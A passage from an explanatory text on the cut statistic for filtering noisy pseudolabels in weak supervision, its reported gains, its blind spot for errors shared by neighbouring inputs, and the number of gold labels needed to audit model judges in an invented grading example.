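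2. For each input $i$, add up the weights of the connections to inputs with a different pseudolabel. Call the total $J_i$.
3. Compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that $J_i$ would have if the pseudolabels were distributed at random, and calculate

$$Z_i = \frac{J_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

4. Keep the fraction $\beta$ of inputs with the lowest $Z_i$ and train the end model on those.

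If $P$ is the share of inputs with the same pseudolabel as input $i$, the random baseline has mean $\mu_i = (1-P)\sum_j w_{ij}$ and variance $\sigma_i^2 = P(1-P)\sum_j w_{ij}^2$.

Lang and colleagues tested this on 70 combinations of five label models, seven text datasets and two end models. Selecting a subset improved the end model in 61 of them, and the average gain was 3.65 points. The largest gain was 19 points, on SemEval with data programming. They used gold labels to choose $\beta$, but 100 labels worked almost as well as the full validation sets. Without gold labels, keeping 60% of the data gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

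These gains are larger than most of those from input-dependent label models, and the cut statistic doesn't estimate any source's accuracy. Its results depend on the embedding. On film reviews, the end model reached 87.2% accuracy with an embedding model already trained on sentiment and 81.9% with a general one. This suggests that a supervised model that represents the task well could supply useful embeddings for checking its own supervision.

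Lang and colleagues tried replacing each doubtful label with its neighbours' majority label instead of discarding it, but this largely failed to improve the labels or the end model. If most labels near a difficult boundary are wrong, relabeling spreads the errors, while discarding only reduces the amount of data.

Neither step corrects errors that neighbouring inputs share. If the two labels are equally common and all connections have the same weight, an input whose 20 neighbours all have the opposite pseudolabel gets $Z = 4.5$, and one whose neighbours all share its pseudolabel gets $Z = -4.5$, whether that label is right or wrong. On short calculations, where the label model is right about 95% of the time, a correct label typically has one neighbour with the opposite pseudolabel and gets $Z = -4.0$. On long derivations, a polished wrong answer can have the same pseudolabel as the polished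 answers around it and get $-4.5$. The cut statistic would therefore keep the judges' systematic mistakes in preference to many correct labels.

This follows from the formula, but the tests above don't measure it. It also assumes that the embedding groups long derivations by polish. If the embedding instead grouped them by whether the argument is sound, correct and incorrect verdicts would sit next to each other, and the errors would stand out.

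### What a direct audit costs

Gold labels avoid the need to guess which of these situations applies. If a judge is right 80% of the time in a region, 100 gold labels from that region measure its accuracy with a 95% margin of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points. Ten regions therefore need 1,000 gold labels. Halving the margin to 4 points takes four times as many. The same labels measure every source that votes on those inputs, so adding another judge costs nothing extra.

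Each margin misses the true accuracy 5% of the time, so with ten regions there is a 40% chance that at least one margin does. To be 95% sure that all ten margins include the true accuracy, the company would have to accept margins of about 11 points or collect around 200 labels per region.

Detecting a large failure takes far fewer gold labels. In the invented case, the judges' accuracy drops from 90% to 59% on long derivations. With 25 gold labels from those derivations, the margin of error around 59% is 19 points, which excludes both 90% and the label model's estimate of 95%. But even a few gold labels can be hard to get, because the questions a model judge gets wrong may also be the ones that take an expert an hour to grade, or that experts themselves sometimes get wrong.

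The votes can help the company decide which answers to grade first. It could concentrate on long derivations where the judges outvote the check, which it can identify without gold labels. The judges are right on 27% of these, or about five in 20. If they were right on half, a sample of 20 would have five or fewer correct judgments only 2% of the time, so 20 labels would usually be enough to show that the company should follow the check there.

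Such a sample can't reveal mistakes that all three sources share. The sources agree on about half of the long derivations, and they are wrong on 14% of those. Finding these errors would require gold labels for answers on which the sources agree.
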